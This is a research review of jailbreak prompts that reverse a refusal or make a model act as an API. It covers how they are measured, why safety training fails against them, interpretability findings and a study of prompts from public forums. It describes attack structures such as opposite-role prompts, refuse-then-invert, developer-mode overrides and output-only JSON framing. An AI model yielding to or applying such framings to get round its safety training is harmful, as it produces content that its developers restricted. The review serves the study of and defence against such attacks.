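# Jailbreak prompts that reverse a refusal or imitate an API: what studies have found

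## The two kinds of prompt and how success is counted

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce content its safety training would otherwise make it refuse. People have shared such prompts online since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Some try to reverse the refusal by telling the model to say the opposite of what it normally would. Others tell the model to act as an API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another, and return only output without comment. Researchers have measured both kinds, though rarely in isolation, and their figures are hard to interpret without knowing what they counted as success.

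### How a chat model learns to refuse

A chat model starts as a network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers then train it on instructions paired with good replies. Most also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare replies and training shifts the model towards the ones they preferred. Safety training teaches the model to decline harmful requests through much the same methods, using examples of such requests paired with refusals, and preferences that favour refusing. The same network therefore learns both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, and a prompt can set these two lessons against each other.

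Training a model to follow instructions does not by itself teach it to refuse harmful ones. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked six models questions on 13 forbidden topics without using a jailbreak. Dolly, an open model released without RLHF, answered about 86% of them on average. GPT-3.5, the RLHF-trained model then behind ChatGPT, still answered 41%. Much of that came from topics such as legal and financial advice, which the models refused less often than illegal activity.

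Safety training is usually not the only protection. An application developer can put standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's prompt. A company can also run a guard classifier, a separate model that screens the main model's inputs or outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, counts both system prompts and RLHF as technical restrictions, and defines a jailbreak as a direct attack meant to get around restrictions on a model's output. Someone testing a finished product sees only what gets through all the layers, and may not be able to tell which layer stopped a request.

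Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey common in computer security), formally define a successful jailbreak. The attacker transforms a harmful request that the model would normally refuse, then sends the result, the jailbreak prompt, to the model. The attack succeeds if the reply fulfils the intent of the original request. The check uses the original request because the transformation may have changed the wording beyond recognition.

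With a static prompt, the attacker wraps the same text around every request. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the prompt after each reply. The difference matters for any claim about defences, because a model that resists a static prompt may still comply if the attacker keeps revising it.

### Instruction reversal

Instruction reversal means telling a model to produce the opposite of its refusal, or of its normal answer. It comes in two forms.

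One kind of prompt asks for two answers. Shen and colleagues sorted 1,405 jailbreak prompts from forums, websites and datasets into clusters by the similarity of their text, and labelled one of the 11 largest clusters "Opposite". Its prompts set up two roles, one that responds normally and one that always opposes the first. These prompts do not depend on a refusal. If the question were harmless, the second role would give an opinion contrary to the first.

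The other kind of prompt relies on a refusal. It tells the model to write a refusal first and then write the opposite, which would seemingly mean helping with the request. Failure First, a research programme that tests AI systems against adversarial prompts, calls this semantic inversion. Someone has to read the resulting text to find out whether it really contains the forbidden content.

### API-style framing

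An API-style prompt tells a model to act as a programming interface or a program that returns only raw or structured output. It might ask for JSON, a common data format made of named fields, and forbid any explanation or warning. A refusal is usually explanatory prose, so it has no obvious place in that output.

Among the clusters that Shen and colleagues found, the one they call "Virtualization" is the most similar to API imitation. These prompts first set up a fictional world in which the model acts as a virtual machine, then put their other instructions inside it. They also ask the model to pretend to be a machine, but they need not demand bare output.

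### Override and injection

Both kinds of prompt are easy to confuse with instruction override, which tells a model that its earlier rules are cancelled or that a special mode is on. An override does not ask for the opposite of anything, and it need not prescribe a format. One prompt can combine all three.

The terminology has been inconsistent. For *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), researchers interviewed people who probed language models by hand, mostly out of curiosity or for fun, and asked what they called the activity. Six participants said prompt engineering, four said red teaming, four said prompt injection and two said jailbreaking. Shen and colleagues, writing in the same period, use "prompt injection" for a command to disregard earlier instructions, which is an override.

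Prompt injection now more often means instructions hidden in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, and notes that the victim is often the user. It keeps a second term, direct prompt injection, for a user who adds instructions on top of more trusted ones from the application's designer. *SoK* (2026), a different survey from the one by Xu and colleagues and devoted to a catalogue of injections called PIAtlas, draws the line in a way that I find hard to improve on

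A jailbreak is defined by its goal and target, while an injection is defined by how it works. Getting a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor is an injection that breaks only the shop's rules. A trick that draws forbidden content from a model with no system prompt is only a jailbreak, because there are no application instructions to override. An attack can be both, as when a hidden instruction in a document carries a jailbreak.

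### Claimed and real interfaces

A user's prompt that tells a model it is an API does not change the model's settings, so the model can still answer in prose. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) represents a reply as R = L(P; φ), where L is the system, P is the prompt and φ is the configuration, which includes settings such as the system prompt, the length limit and the degree of randomness. In this notation, an API-style prompt from a user changes P but not φ.

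Real interface controls are part of φ. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documents a feature that lets a developer send a schema (a formal description of the fields a reply must have) in its own part of the request, separate from the message. The provider's software then enforces the schema by constrained decoding, a procedure described in *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025). Before each token is generated, the software works out which tokens the schema allows, given the reply so far. The model scores every token it knows, the software removes those the schema forbids, and the next token is chosen from the rest. If the schema requires a number at some point, the model cannot write an apology there, whatever the prompt contains.

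Asking a model for a format is much less reliable than enforcing it. Geng and colleagues tested a small Llama model on thousands of real schemas, with and without enforcement. Compliance was lowest when the model had only instructions and two examples. A larger model would presumably do better, but Anthropic warns developers that even careful prompting can produce invalid syntax and missing fields.

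Real APIs can also return refusals, although these prompts present an API as a channel without them. If a schema includes a free text field, the model can refuse there. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, when classifiers intervene during a streamed reply from Claude 4 or later models, the reply ends with a code that marks it as a refusal. The developer's program receives this refusal as a successful response, so software that checks only for errors will miss it.

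### Counting successes

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that a study counts as having produced the forbidden content:

ASR = (attempts judged successful ÷ all attempts) × 100%

The survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024) gives the common definition of attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of requests in a test set for which the attack succeeds. Studies differ in what they count. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counts attempts, so a request that the testers attack in several ways counts several times. Other studies try each request many times and record a success if any try works, which raises the ASR.

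A judge decides whether a jailbreak succeeded. The judge may be a person, a list of words that typically appear in refusals, or another language model. The red-team study used five judges and required four votes to count a success. Instruction reversal can cause judging errors because a reply can contain both a genuine refusal and the forbidden content. A word list would score such a reply as a failed jailbreak. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, avoid this error by scoring what a reply does, not what it says it does, because they found that the two often differ.

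Li and colleagues also sort replies into full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance. A study's main success rate can change depending on whether it counts only full answers as successes (strict success) or also counts partial or hedged ones (broad success).

The baseline rate is the share of the same requests that the model answers without a jailbreak, and it is often well above zero. Li and colleagues sent 200 plain harmful requests to each of 16 models, which complied 21% of the time overall (17% fully and 4% partially). Rates for individual models ranged from 8% to 38%. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), one set of baseline runs gave 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4, 4.6% for GPT-4o and 32.4% for Vicuna, an older open model. An ASR of 35% would therefore be a large increase over the baseline for Claude Sonnet 4 but a very small one for Vicuna.

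For example, a tester might send a model 50 harmful requests, first on their own and then inside a jailbreak prompt.

| | Full answers | Partial answers | Refusals | Strict rate | Broad rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests (baseline) | 3 | 2 | 45 | 6% | 10% |
| With the jailbreak | 15 | 10 | 25 | 30% | 50% |

The tester could truthfully report an ASR of 50% on the broad count or 30% on the strict one. The prompt itself accounts for 40 percentage points of the broad figure and 24 of the strict one. Subtracting the strict baseline from the broad ASR would give 44 points, which is meaningless because it mixes the two counts.

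Even the correct difference is a net figure, because a jailbreak can also make a model refuse questions it would otherwise have answered. Shen and colleagues found that on some topics, including political lobbying, models answered more often without the jailbreak prompts, mainly because badly designed prompts led them to decline.

### Where the evidence sits

Few studies isolate either framing. Xu and colleagues divide jailbreaks into seven types by mechanism, and neither instruction reversal nor API-style framing is one of them. Both would probably fall under "strategy-based" attacks, a broad class of hand-designed manipulative techniques. NIST's list includes role-play and "style injection", which means telling the model to use or avoid certain syntax or writing styles. API-style framing has elements of both. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* groups fixed templates by output style, persona and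 disguise, and a prompt that casts the model as a program with a set output format could fit under output style or persona.

The "Opposite" cluster comes closer to being its own category, but Shen and colleagues also found that forum prompts often combine several techniques, so the cluster's success rate may not reflect reversal alone. This problem is greater for the broader classes. A high attack success rate for strategy-based attacks could come almost entirely from techniques unrelated to opposites or interfaces. Only a test that varies the framing while keeping the rest of the prompt fixed would show whether it does.

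## Why these prompts can work: theory and measurements inside models

Researchers have proposed general explanations of jailbreaks that apply to both instruction reversal and API-style framing. Some are based on how developers train models, and others on measurements of a model's internal activity while it reads a prompt. Outside researchers can make these measurements only on models whose internals are public.

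### Two ways for safety training to fail

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two failure modes of safety training. One is competing objectives, in which a model's training to follow instructions and predict text conflicts with its training to refuse. The model may answer if refusing would mean ignoring a harmless-looking instruction or writing something very unlikely to follow the text so far.

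The other is mismatched generalization. Developers pretrain a model on far more varied text than they use for safety training, so the model gains abilities that safety training never covered. It may understand a request in an unfamiliar form and follow it instead of refusing.

Wei and colleagues tested the idea of competing objectives by writing instructions that ruled out the usual phrasing of a refusal. GPT-4 then gave forbidden content for 8 of 32 harmful requests, compared with 1 without a jailbreak. When they inverted the instructions to encourage apologies and caveats, it did so for none of them. The content of the instructions therefore mattered, not just the presence of a list of rules around the request.

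To test mismatched generalization, the researchers sent GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 requests in a text encoding that people do not normally write in. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to decode them, while GPT-4 decoded them and answered about a third of the harmful ones. GPT-4's extra ability had therefore created a weakness that the older model did not have.

Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not solve either problem. The training method behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, rewards replies that people prefer but also penalises the model for moving too far from its pretrained state. The objective therefore includes some trade-off between safety and ordinary text prediction. Larger models also gain new abilities, and safety training has to cover each of them.

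This evidence is indirect because Wei and colleagues could not inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models, a limitation they acknowledged. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two failure modes a hypothesis and says the reasons safeguards fail are not well enough understood. The two ideas are also loose enough that many jailbreaks fit both, which makes them easier to apply than to refute.

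### Applying the two ideas to reversal and API-style framing

Instruction reversal fits the competing-objectives explanation fairly well. A prompt that sets up two opposed roles gives the model a format to complete, and answering in only one role would leave the task half done. When a prompt asks for a refusal and then its opposite, the first part is consistent with safety training, so the conflict arises only in the second part, after the model has started following the prompt. Wei and colleagues count a similar jailbreak, which circulated in 2023, as a case of competing objectives. It had the model lecture the user about content policy before turning to the request.

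Mismatched generalization could also contribute. In ordinary safety training, a refusal is usually the whole reply, so a model may have seen few examples where it refuses first and then has to keep the rest of the reply safe. It may also have seen few requests in which the harmful part is an instruction to negate something harmless.

API-style framing fits both ideas about equally. Wei and colleagues list unusual output formats, such as JSON, under mismatched generalization, since the refusals in safety training would mostly have been in prose. But many API-style prompts also forbid explanations and warnings, which puts following instructions in conflict with refusing. If the format matters, asking for JSON should raise the success rate even when the output has an obvious place for a refusal. A ban on commentary should have a similar effect in a prompt that asks for prose if the ban is what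 matters.

The two explanations also suggest different remedies. Developers could fix a gap in coverage by training models on refusals in JSON, but more examples would not remove a conflict between objectives. The gap may already be narrower than it was in 2023, because structured output is now a standard product feature and developers have good reason to train for it. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether safety training now covers it as well.

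Training against one framing can be effective but crude. Wei and colleagues found that Claude v1.3 refused every request they put inside a role-play jailbreak, including a harmless one added as a control. The model had apparently learned to refuse the role-play framing itself, and other kinds of jailbreak still worked on it.

### Safety training and the first few words

A more specific account is that safety training mostly changes how a model starts its reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared chat models from the Llama 2 and Gemma families with their base models, which had no safety training. They gave both versions the same harmful answers and measured how much their next-token predictions differed at each token. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

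A small piece of arithmetic shows why this can look like success. Let x be a harmful request and h a harmful answer whose first token is h₁. The probability that the model writes the whole answer is

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁)

Training can bring this product close to zero by shrinking only the first factor. The second factor can stay close to 1, so a reply that starts as a harmful answer is likely to continue as one. Qi and colleagues found that the chance of the chat models they tested producing harmful content rose from near zero to over 50% once enough of a harmful answer was already in place.

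The opposite case matters more for instruction reversal. Qi and colleagues gave the base models 330 harmful requests and made each reply begin with a short refusal.

| Base model | Harmful replies, free opening | Harmful replies, refusal as opening |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.6% | 2.1% to 16.4%, depending on the wording |
| Gemma-7B | 85.4% | 1.0% to 14.1%, depending on the wording |

These models had never had safety training, so they must have learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually leads to more refusal. Safety training can take advantage of this, because a model that reliably opens with a refusal will usually keep refusing. The Llama chat model opened with one of two stock phrases on 96% of the harmful requests.

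Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training data does little to teach a model anything deeper than refusing at the start of a reply. People who write example replies do not start a harmful answer and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model gets feedback only on its own replies, and once it has learned to refuse at the start, it rarely writes a harmful opening that could be penalised.

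Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a mathematical explanation. Training changes a model in proportion to a gradient, which measures how much a small change in each parameter would affect the result. When a model is already nearly certain of the next token, that gradient is small. Suppose the base model gives every later token of a refusal a probability above 1 − ε. Lyu and colleagues prove that the gradient of its next-token probabilities at those positions is then smaller than

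C × √(2ε)

where C is a limit on how strongly the parameters affect the model's raw scores. As ε approaches zero, so does the gradient, and the later tokens of the refusal teach the model almost nothing new.

Real models are much less certain than the proof requires. Lyu and colleagues tested two Llama base models on 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5. When ε is 0.5, the bound equals C, so it no longer shows that the gradient is small. Lyu and colleagues therefore present the measurement as support for a softer version of their assumption. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a partly different explanation, in which early tokens depend on shorter chains of computation in training and so receive a stronger signal.

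Safety training does not seem to have to be shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a different order of training on three models and measured how strongly each model suppressed unsafe tokens at each position in a reply. Total suppression was about three times that of the standard method. Between positions 20 and 100, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that learns to assess a conversation before deciding how to respond, with the effect of training spread across the assessment. Both papers still treat shallow training as the normal case.

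### When a reply opens with a refusal and goes on

Qi and colleagues found that even base models without safety training were mostly safe when their responses began with a refusal. Taken at face value, this implies that a jailbreak prompt that asks for a refusal first should usually fail.

Unlike the prompts in those experiments, however, an instruction reversal prompt tells the model to write something after the refusal, so further refusal may no longer be the most likely continuation. If the reply does turn from refusal to compliance, it does so far enough in that shallow safety training has little influence. The same findings therefore support opposite predictions, depending on whether the reply's opening words or the prompt's instruction has more effect on what follows.

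Lyu and colleagues later demonstrated an attack in which models gave harmful answers even after a long stretch of refusal in the same reply. The attack required more access than the ability to write prompts, so it does not show that a prompt alone often has this effect.

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports the same pattern in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model, after fine-tuning on harmful data. The researchers grouped 110 harmful requests by how strongly the model was initially inclined to refuse them. In one of the middle groups, 9 of 10 replies opened with a refusal and then gave harmful content. Of these results, this is the closest to what a reversal prompt asks for, but it covers only ten requests, and the fine-tuning had already damaged the model's safety training.

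The decision to refuse comes before the words of the refusal. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) examined seven open models at the last token of the prompt, before any of the reply existed. A simple classifier used the model's internal state at that point to predict whether it would refuse. Given one prompt that the model went on to refuse and one that it did not, the classifier gave the refused prompt the higher score more than 99% of the time. In Qwen2.5-7B, the model studied most closely, "sorry" became the top prediction only at layer 22 or 23 of 28. Of that model's 91 refusals of harmful requests, 87 began with the same four words.

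A model that writes a refusal because the prompt told it to may therefore not be in the state that normally precedes one. It could just be following an instruction, in which case the opening words would be weak evidence about the rest of the reply. Researchers could test this by applying a classifier like Howard and colleagues' to reversal prompts and comparing its predictions with what the model writes next.

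A model may also detect that its reply has become harmful but continue anyway. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that internal signs of harmfulness grow clearer as a harmful reply gets longer. These signs are strong when the researchers insert the formatting tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, but weak in the tokens of the reply itself.

This applies less directly to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four open reasoning models and found that the chain of thought influences whether the model refuses. When they held the chain of thought fixed, the outcome varied much less between attempts. In models that had learned to reason by imitating a larger model, small differences in the first sentence of the reasoning could completely determine whether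 the model refused. The start of the text may therefore still be decisive in such models, but that text is the reasoning, which the user may never see.

### The Waluigi conjecture

A more speculative idea, the "Waluigi effect", would explain instruction reversal in particular. Cleo Nardo conjectured in a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong that teaching a model a behaviour makes the opposite behaviour easier to bring out. The name comes from Waluigi, the villainous counterpart to Nintendo's hero Luigi. On this view, a model that has learned to play a polite, rule-following assistant has also learned most of what it needs to play the reverse, so a short prompt might be enough to switch it. Fiction often pairs a character with its opposite, and models learn from a great deal of fiction.

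Wei and colleagues cite the post among online discussions of jailbreaks, but their experiments do not test its claim. A successful reversal prompt would not confirm the claim either, because models can follow an instruction to write the opposite of almost anything. Competing objectives would explain the success without assuming that safety training had made the opposite easier to elicit.

A proper test would compare the same model before and after training. Harmful requests are a poor choice because base models answer many of them without a jailbreak, as results from Qi and colleagues show. It would be better to train in a harmless new habit, such as praising one city whenever the model gives travel advice. Researchers would measure how much prompting it takes to make the model criticize that city before and after the training. If the conjecture is right, it should take less prompting after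 the training, and less still after more training.

The test would also need a control, since training might make the model easier to steer with prompts in general, or more likely to talk about that city. The researcher could check whether training also made it easier to get the model to criticize a different city, or to say something odd but neutral about the first one. If only the exact opposite of the trained habit became easier to elicit, the conjecture would have some support.

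### One internal mechanism or many

Findings about other types of jailbreak should carry over to reversal and API-style prompts if all of them work in the same way inside a model. Otherwise, these two types need their own studies. To find out, researchers have studied activations, the numbers that a model computes at each layer for each token. They treat the activations at one position as a vector and look for directions that correspond to a concept or a kind of prompt.

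Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, studied two Vicuna models, Qwen1.5 14B Chat and MPT 7B Chat. They collected 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests, and did most of their analysis on the types that worked. For each type they computed a jailbreak vector:

v = average of (activations with the jailbreak − activations without it)

The researchers took activations from a middle layer at the last token of each prompt. The collection includes prompts similar to both framings. One type asks for a normal answer and then an unrestricted one, which resembles the two-role form of instruction reversal, though it also contains an override. Two other types ask for output in JSON.

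Ball and colleagues found that the vectors were fairly similar when compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Every pair scored above zero, and most scored between 0.4 and 0.6. They then took jailbreaks that had already succeeded and subtracted one type's vector from the model's activations while it wrote its reply. On average, this cut the success rate from 100% to below 15% for every vector they tried, and usually to below 5%. The vectors from the two-answer and JSON types worked about as well as the others. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left between 57% and 71% of the jailbreaks working.

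One possibility is that the shared component is a weakening of the model's internal signal that a request is harmful. Ball and colleagues measured this signal with a harmfulness vector, which they built by comparing harmful questions with harmless rewrites of them. Successful jailbreaks weakened the signal in most of the models, most clearly in Vicuna 13B and least in MPT 7B. But the jailbreaks that weakened it most were not the most successful, and on Qwen one persona-based jailbreak weakened it relatively little and still worked 97% of the time.

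A model can also recognise harm and answer anyway. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) cites work by Zou and colleagues in which the model correctly represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. Ball and colleagues note that the work by Zou and colleagues covered only two types of jailbreak. Kumar and Ahuja also cite Zhao and colleagues, who found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Ball and colleagues point out that either failure mode from *Jailbroken* could lead a model to answer a request it recognises as harmful. The model might recognise the harm in an unfamiliar kind of prompt without this triggering a refusal, or its tendency to follow instructions might be stronger than its tendency to refuse.

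Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached a different conclusion about a shared mechanism. They ran 10,800 jailbreak attempts, covering 35 methods, on five open models from the Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Qwen families. They then trained probes, small classifiers that use a model's activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the jailbreak will succeed. With methods seen in training, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% on the other two, compared with 50% for guessing.

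The probes did much worse on jailbreak methods left out of their training. Kirch and colleagues held out each of the ten most successful methods in turn. Average accuracy was typically below 70% and often below chance, so features that predicted success for familiar methods could predict failure for a new one. The probes transferred consistently well only on the Ministral model. Kirch and colleagues concluded that different jailbreaks exploit distinct features of a prompt.

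*ASGUARD* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) provides some support for this from one type of jailbreak, which changes the tense of a request. In four open models, the study found a small set of attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that were involved when this jailbreak succeeded but not when it failed. Switching off those heads lowered its success rate by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with about 1 or 2 for randomly chosen heads. Part of the mechanism therefore seems specific to this jailbreak, although most of the successful attempts still succeeded without those heads.

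### Where the studies clash

Ball and colleagues found a shared component, while Kirch and colleagues found features that mostly do not transfer. These findings do conflict, but less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Ball and colleagues compared prompts with and without a jailbreak, while Kirch and colleagues compared successful jailbreaks with failed ones. A change that every jailbreak causes, whether or not it works, would show up clearly in the first comparison but barely in the second.

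The similarity that Ball and colleagues found is also only partial. If two vectors of the same length each combine a shared part with an unrelated remainder, a cosine similarity of 0.5 means that the shared part accounts for half of each vector's squared length. The other half could reflect features specific to one type of jailbreak. Restoring refusal by subtracting a vector also doesn't show what had removed it. If every jailbreak vector includes some movement away from refusal, subtracting any of them will push the model back towards refusing, even if each jailbreak suppressed refusal in a different way.

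The evidence from Kirch and colleagues also has a weakness, because some methods succeed much more often than others and a probe could do well just by recognising which method a prompt uses. Such a probe would fail on an unfamiliar method even if all the methods shared a mechanism. Kirch and colleagues balanced successes and failures across their whole dataset, but that rules out this problem only if the balance also holds within each method. The two studies also used different models and judges. Running both analyses on the same attempts and models would do much to settle the question.

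On present evidence, I would guess that jailbreaks start out differently inside a model and end up in a similar place.

### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

Kumar and Ahuja ask why a particular jailbreak worked on a particular request, rather than looking for a general mechanism. Their method, LOCA, searches for the smallest set of internal changes that would make the model refuse again. It matches the tokens of the jailbreak prompt to those of the plain request, then estimates which change to one concept at one token would bring the model's prediction for its first output token closest to its prediction for the plain request. It makes that change, recalculates and repeats, up to 20 times. The concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into parts that people can often interpret.

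They tested four open models on successful jailbreaks from Kirch and colleagues' dataset, which had 225 suitable cases for Llama-3.1-8B and 438 for Gemma-3-27B. On Llama, LOCA needed six to eight changes on average in the early layers. On Gemma, it needed about nine and succeeded only from the middle layers onwards. Two earlier methods they adapted for comparison usually failed even after 20 changes.

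The location of the changes gives some support to the idea that different jailbreaks lead to a similar result in different ways. In the early layers of the Llama model, LOCA mostly changed tokens in the user's text. By the middle layers, it tended to change punctuation and the formatting tokens that follow the user's text, which are the same for every prompt. This is what one would expect if the model computes whether to refuse from the details of the prompt and then collects the result at a few standard positions. It does not show that different jailbreaks involve the same concepts, because Kumar and Ahuja interpreted only one case in detail.

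In that case, the prompt told the Llama model it was in a privileged developer mode, a form of instruction override. Two changes in a middle layer were enough to restore the refusal: strengthening a concept that is active on harmful requests, and weakening one that is most active on harmless requests for code. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the model was treating the prompt somewhat like an ordinary programming task. A prompt that presents the model as an API might well have the same effect, but one prompt that did not ask for an API is not enough evidence to conclude that. Their interpretation is also uncertain because, in an earlier layer, the method needed five changes, and the last restored refusal by strengthening a concept associated with harmless questions, which they could not explain.

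LOCA would be hard to apply to instruction reversal without modification. To save computation, it relies mainly on the first token of the reply to detect whether the model has gone back to refusing. If a prompt asks for a refusal followed by its opposite, that token may already match an ordinary refusal, even when the reply goes on to give the forbidden content.

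## Prompts collected from public forums

Many of the jailbreaks that researchers try to explain were first written by ordinary users and shared online. Shen and colleagues studied prompts from the first year of this sharing, December 2022 to December 2023. They published a first version of the study in August 2023, covering prompts up to May, and a longer version in 2024. The models they tested are now obsolete, but the study is still a useful historical record of which prompts people shared, how long each kind lasted and how well the same prompts worked on successive versions of one model.

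### Gathering the prompts

Shen and colleagues extracted 15,140 prompts from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. They counted 1,405 of the prompts (9.3%) as jailbreaks. The websites supplied 509 of these, Discord 469, Reddit 425 and the datasets only two.

The researchers relied mostly on users' own labels to identify jailbreaks, counting a prompt if its author had tagged it as one or if it came from a forum or website devoted to jailbreaking. As a check, three people separately classified a sample of 200 jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts. They agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.925 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. This figure measures only agreement among the three, not how often the users' tags were right.

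Most accounts that posted a jailbreak posted only one (632 of 803). Another 28 accounts kept posting for more than 100 days and shared an average of nine prompts each. The most prolific account shared 36 prompts over 250 days.

Most of the jailbreaks came from Reddit and Discord until August 2023, but from September more than three quarters came from websites. One of these websites required users to name the model they were targeting. About 90% of its jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5 and fewer than 3% for GPT-4, so the collection mainly reflects what people tried on one model.

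### Grouping by wording

Shen and colleagues grouped the jailbreaks by comparing every pair using Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into another. They linked two prompts if their similarity score was above 0.5, which was true of about 0.5% of pairs. An algorithm then found 131 clusters of prompts with many links inside each cluster and few links to other prompts. The paper calls these clusters "communities".

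About nine in ten clusters had fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared the prompts in each of these small clusters over 42 days. The study focused on 11 larger clusters, which typically involved about 24 accounts each and lasted around 200 days.

This method is good at finding copies and edited versions of the same text, but it does not group prompts by how they work. If two people each came up with instruction reversal and worded it differently, their prompts would probably end up in separate clusters, so the size of the "Opposite" cluster is not a count of all the reversal prompts in the collection.

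### The "Opposite" and "Virtualization" clusters

| | "Opposite" | "Virtualization" |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts found by May 2023 | 19 | 9 |
| Accounts that shared them, whole study | 14 | 7 |
| Average length in tokens | 454 | 850 |
| First and last seen | 8 January to 20 August 2023 | 28 February to 7 May 2023 |

The first "Opposite" prompt dates from the same day as the oldest prompt in any of the 11 large clusters. "Virtualization" was the shortest-lived cluster, at 68 days. Its dates and average prompt length are the same in both versions of the study, so apparently no new variants appeared between May and December.

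The most typical "Opposite" prompt, the one closest to all the others in the cluster, only loosely fits the description of two opposed roles. It asks for a normal answer and then one from a persona without restrictions. This is closer to instruction override than to reversal, because an unrestricted answer need not contradict the normal one. Other prompts in the cluster seem to fit the label better, since the researchers say some of them tell the model to disparage its own normal reply.

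The most typical "Virtualization" prompt also mixes techniques. It sets up a fictional world and, somewhat like API-style framing, fixes a layout for every reply. But the layout has room for two answers, one from a persona meant to go against the model's rules, so the prompt has an element of reversal and does not ask for bare output.

Typical prompts from two other large clusters also ask for paired answers. The format was evidently common in 2023, so comparing "Opposite" with the other clusters cannot show how much difference paired answers made.

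### Testing the prompts

Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each large cluster: the earliest, the latest, the most typical and two chosen at random. They used GPT-4 to write 30 questions on each of 13 topics that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, and reviewed the questions by hand. They then put every question to the model five times with every prompt:

13 topics × 30 questions × 5 repeats × 11 clusters × 5 prompts = 107,250 attempts per model

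They also asked the questions without a jailbreak to get a baseline. They counted an attempt as successful if the reply answered the question, but not if it only gave a general description of the subject.

The judge was ChatGLM, an open model that was also one of the six under test. On 400 replies the researchers had labelled by hand, its labels matched theirs 89.8% of the time. Of the replies it marked as successes, 90.9% were correct, and it identified 92.4% of all real successes. The two kinds of error nearly cancelled out, so it overcounted successes by only about 2% in that sample. But these figures imply that it marked about one in seven failed replies as successes, which would inflate the count more in a test where most attempts fail.

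| Model | Baseline rate | Mean ASR | Difference (points) | ASR of the best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | +27.5 | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | +24.3 | 99.9% |
| Vicuna | 47.7% | 65.6% | +17.9 | 95.0% |
| ChatGLM | 59.7% | 68.1% | +8.4 | 97.3% |
| PaLM 2 | 52.8% | 55.5% | +2.7 | 91.0% |
| Dolly | 85.7% | 87.0% | +1.3 | 93.9% |

Dolly has the highest mean ASR in the table, but the prompts made almost no difference because it already answered most of the questions without them. The last column shows what a determined user could have achieved with the best of the 55 prompts. It is a poor guide to how well a typical prompt works, since the researchers could identify the best one only after testing them all.

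The 27.5-point average for GPT-3.5 also understates how well the jailbreak prompts worked on requests the model usually refused. On six topics (fraud, illegal activity, malware, physical harm, hate speech and privacy violations), GPT-3.5 answered only about 9% of the plain questions but about 60% with the prompts, a gain of roughly 51 points. On the other seven topics, it already answered 69% of the plain questions, and the prompts raised this only to 76%.

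The prompts did worse than asking directly on some topics. The success rate on GPT-3.5 fell from 96.7% to 89.6% for political lobbying and from 80.0% to 74.6% for financial advice. On Google's PaLM 2, it fell by about 25 percentage points each for political lobbying, financial advice, legal opinions and pornography. These PaLM 2 losses cancelled out most of the gains on other topics, so its average barely changed.

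### Success rates for the two clusters

In the first version of the study, Shen and colleagues tested three prompts from each of eight clusters on GPT-3.5 and reported an overall ASR for each cluster. The mean was 70.8%, against the same 41.0% baseline. "Opposite" scored 68.6%, and "Virtualization" scored 84.6%, the second highest of the eight.

Each prompt was tried 1,950 times, so chance variation in the model's replies should have had little effect. The choice of prompts is a bigger problem. If two of three prompts always worked and the third never did, the cluster would score 67%, close to the figure for "Opposite". With so few prompts, each combining several techniques, the 16-point gap between the clusters is weak evidence that machine framing worked better than reversal.

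"Opposite" stood out more for its tone. In the longer study, an automated measure of abusive language rated more than 13% of its replies as toxic, compared with almost none for the cluster built around the best-known early persona. Shen and colleagues attribute the toxicity to the instructions to disparage the model's normal answer.

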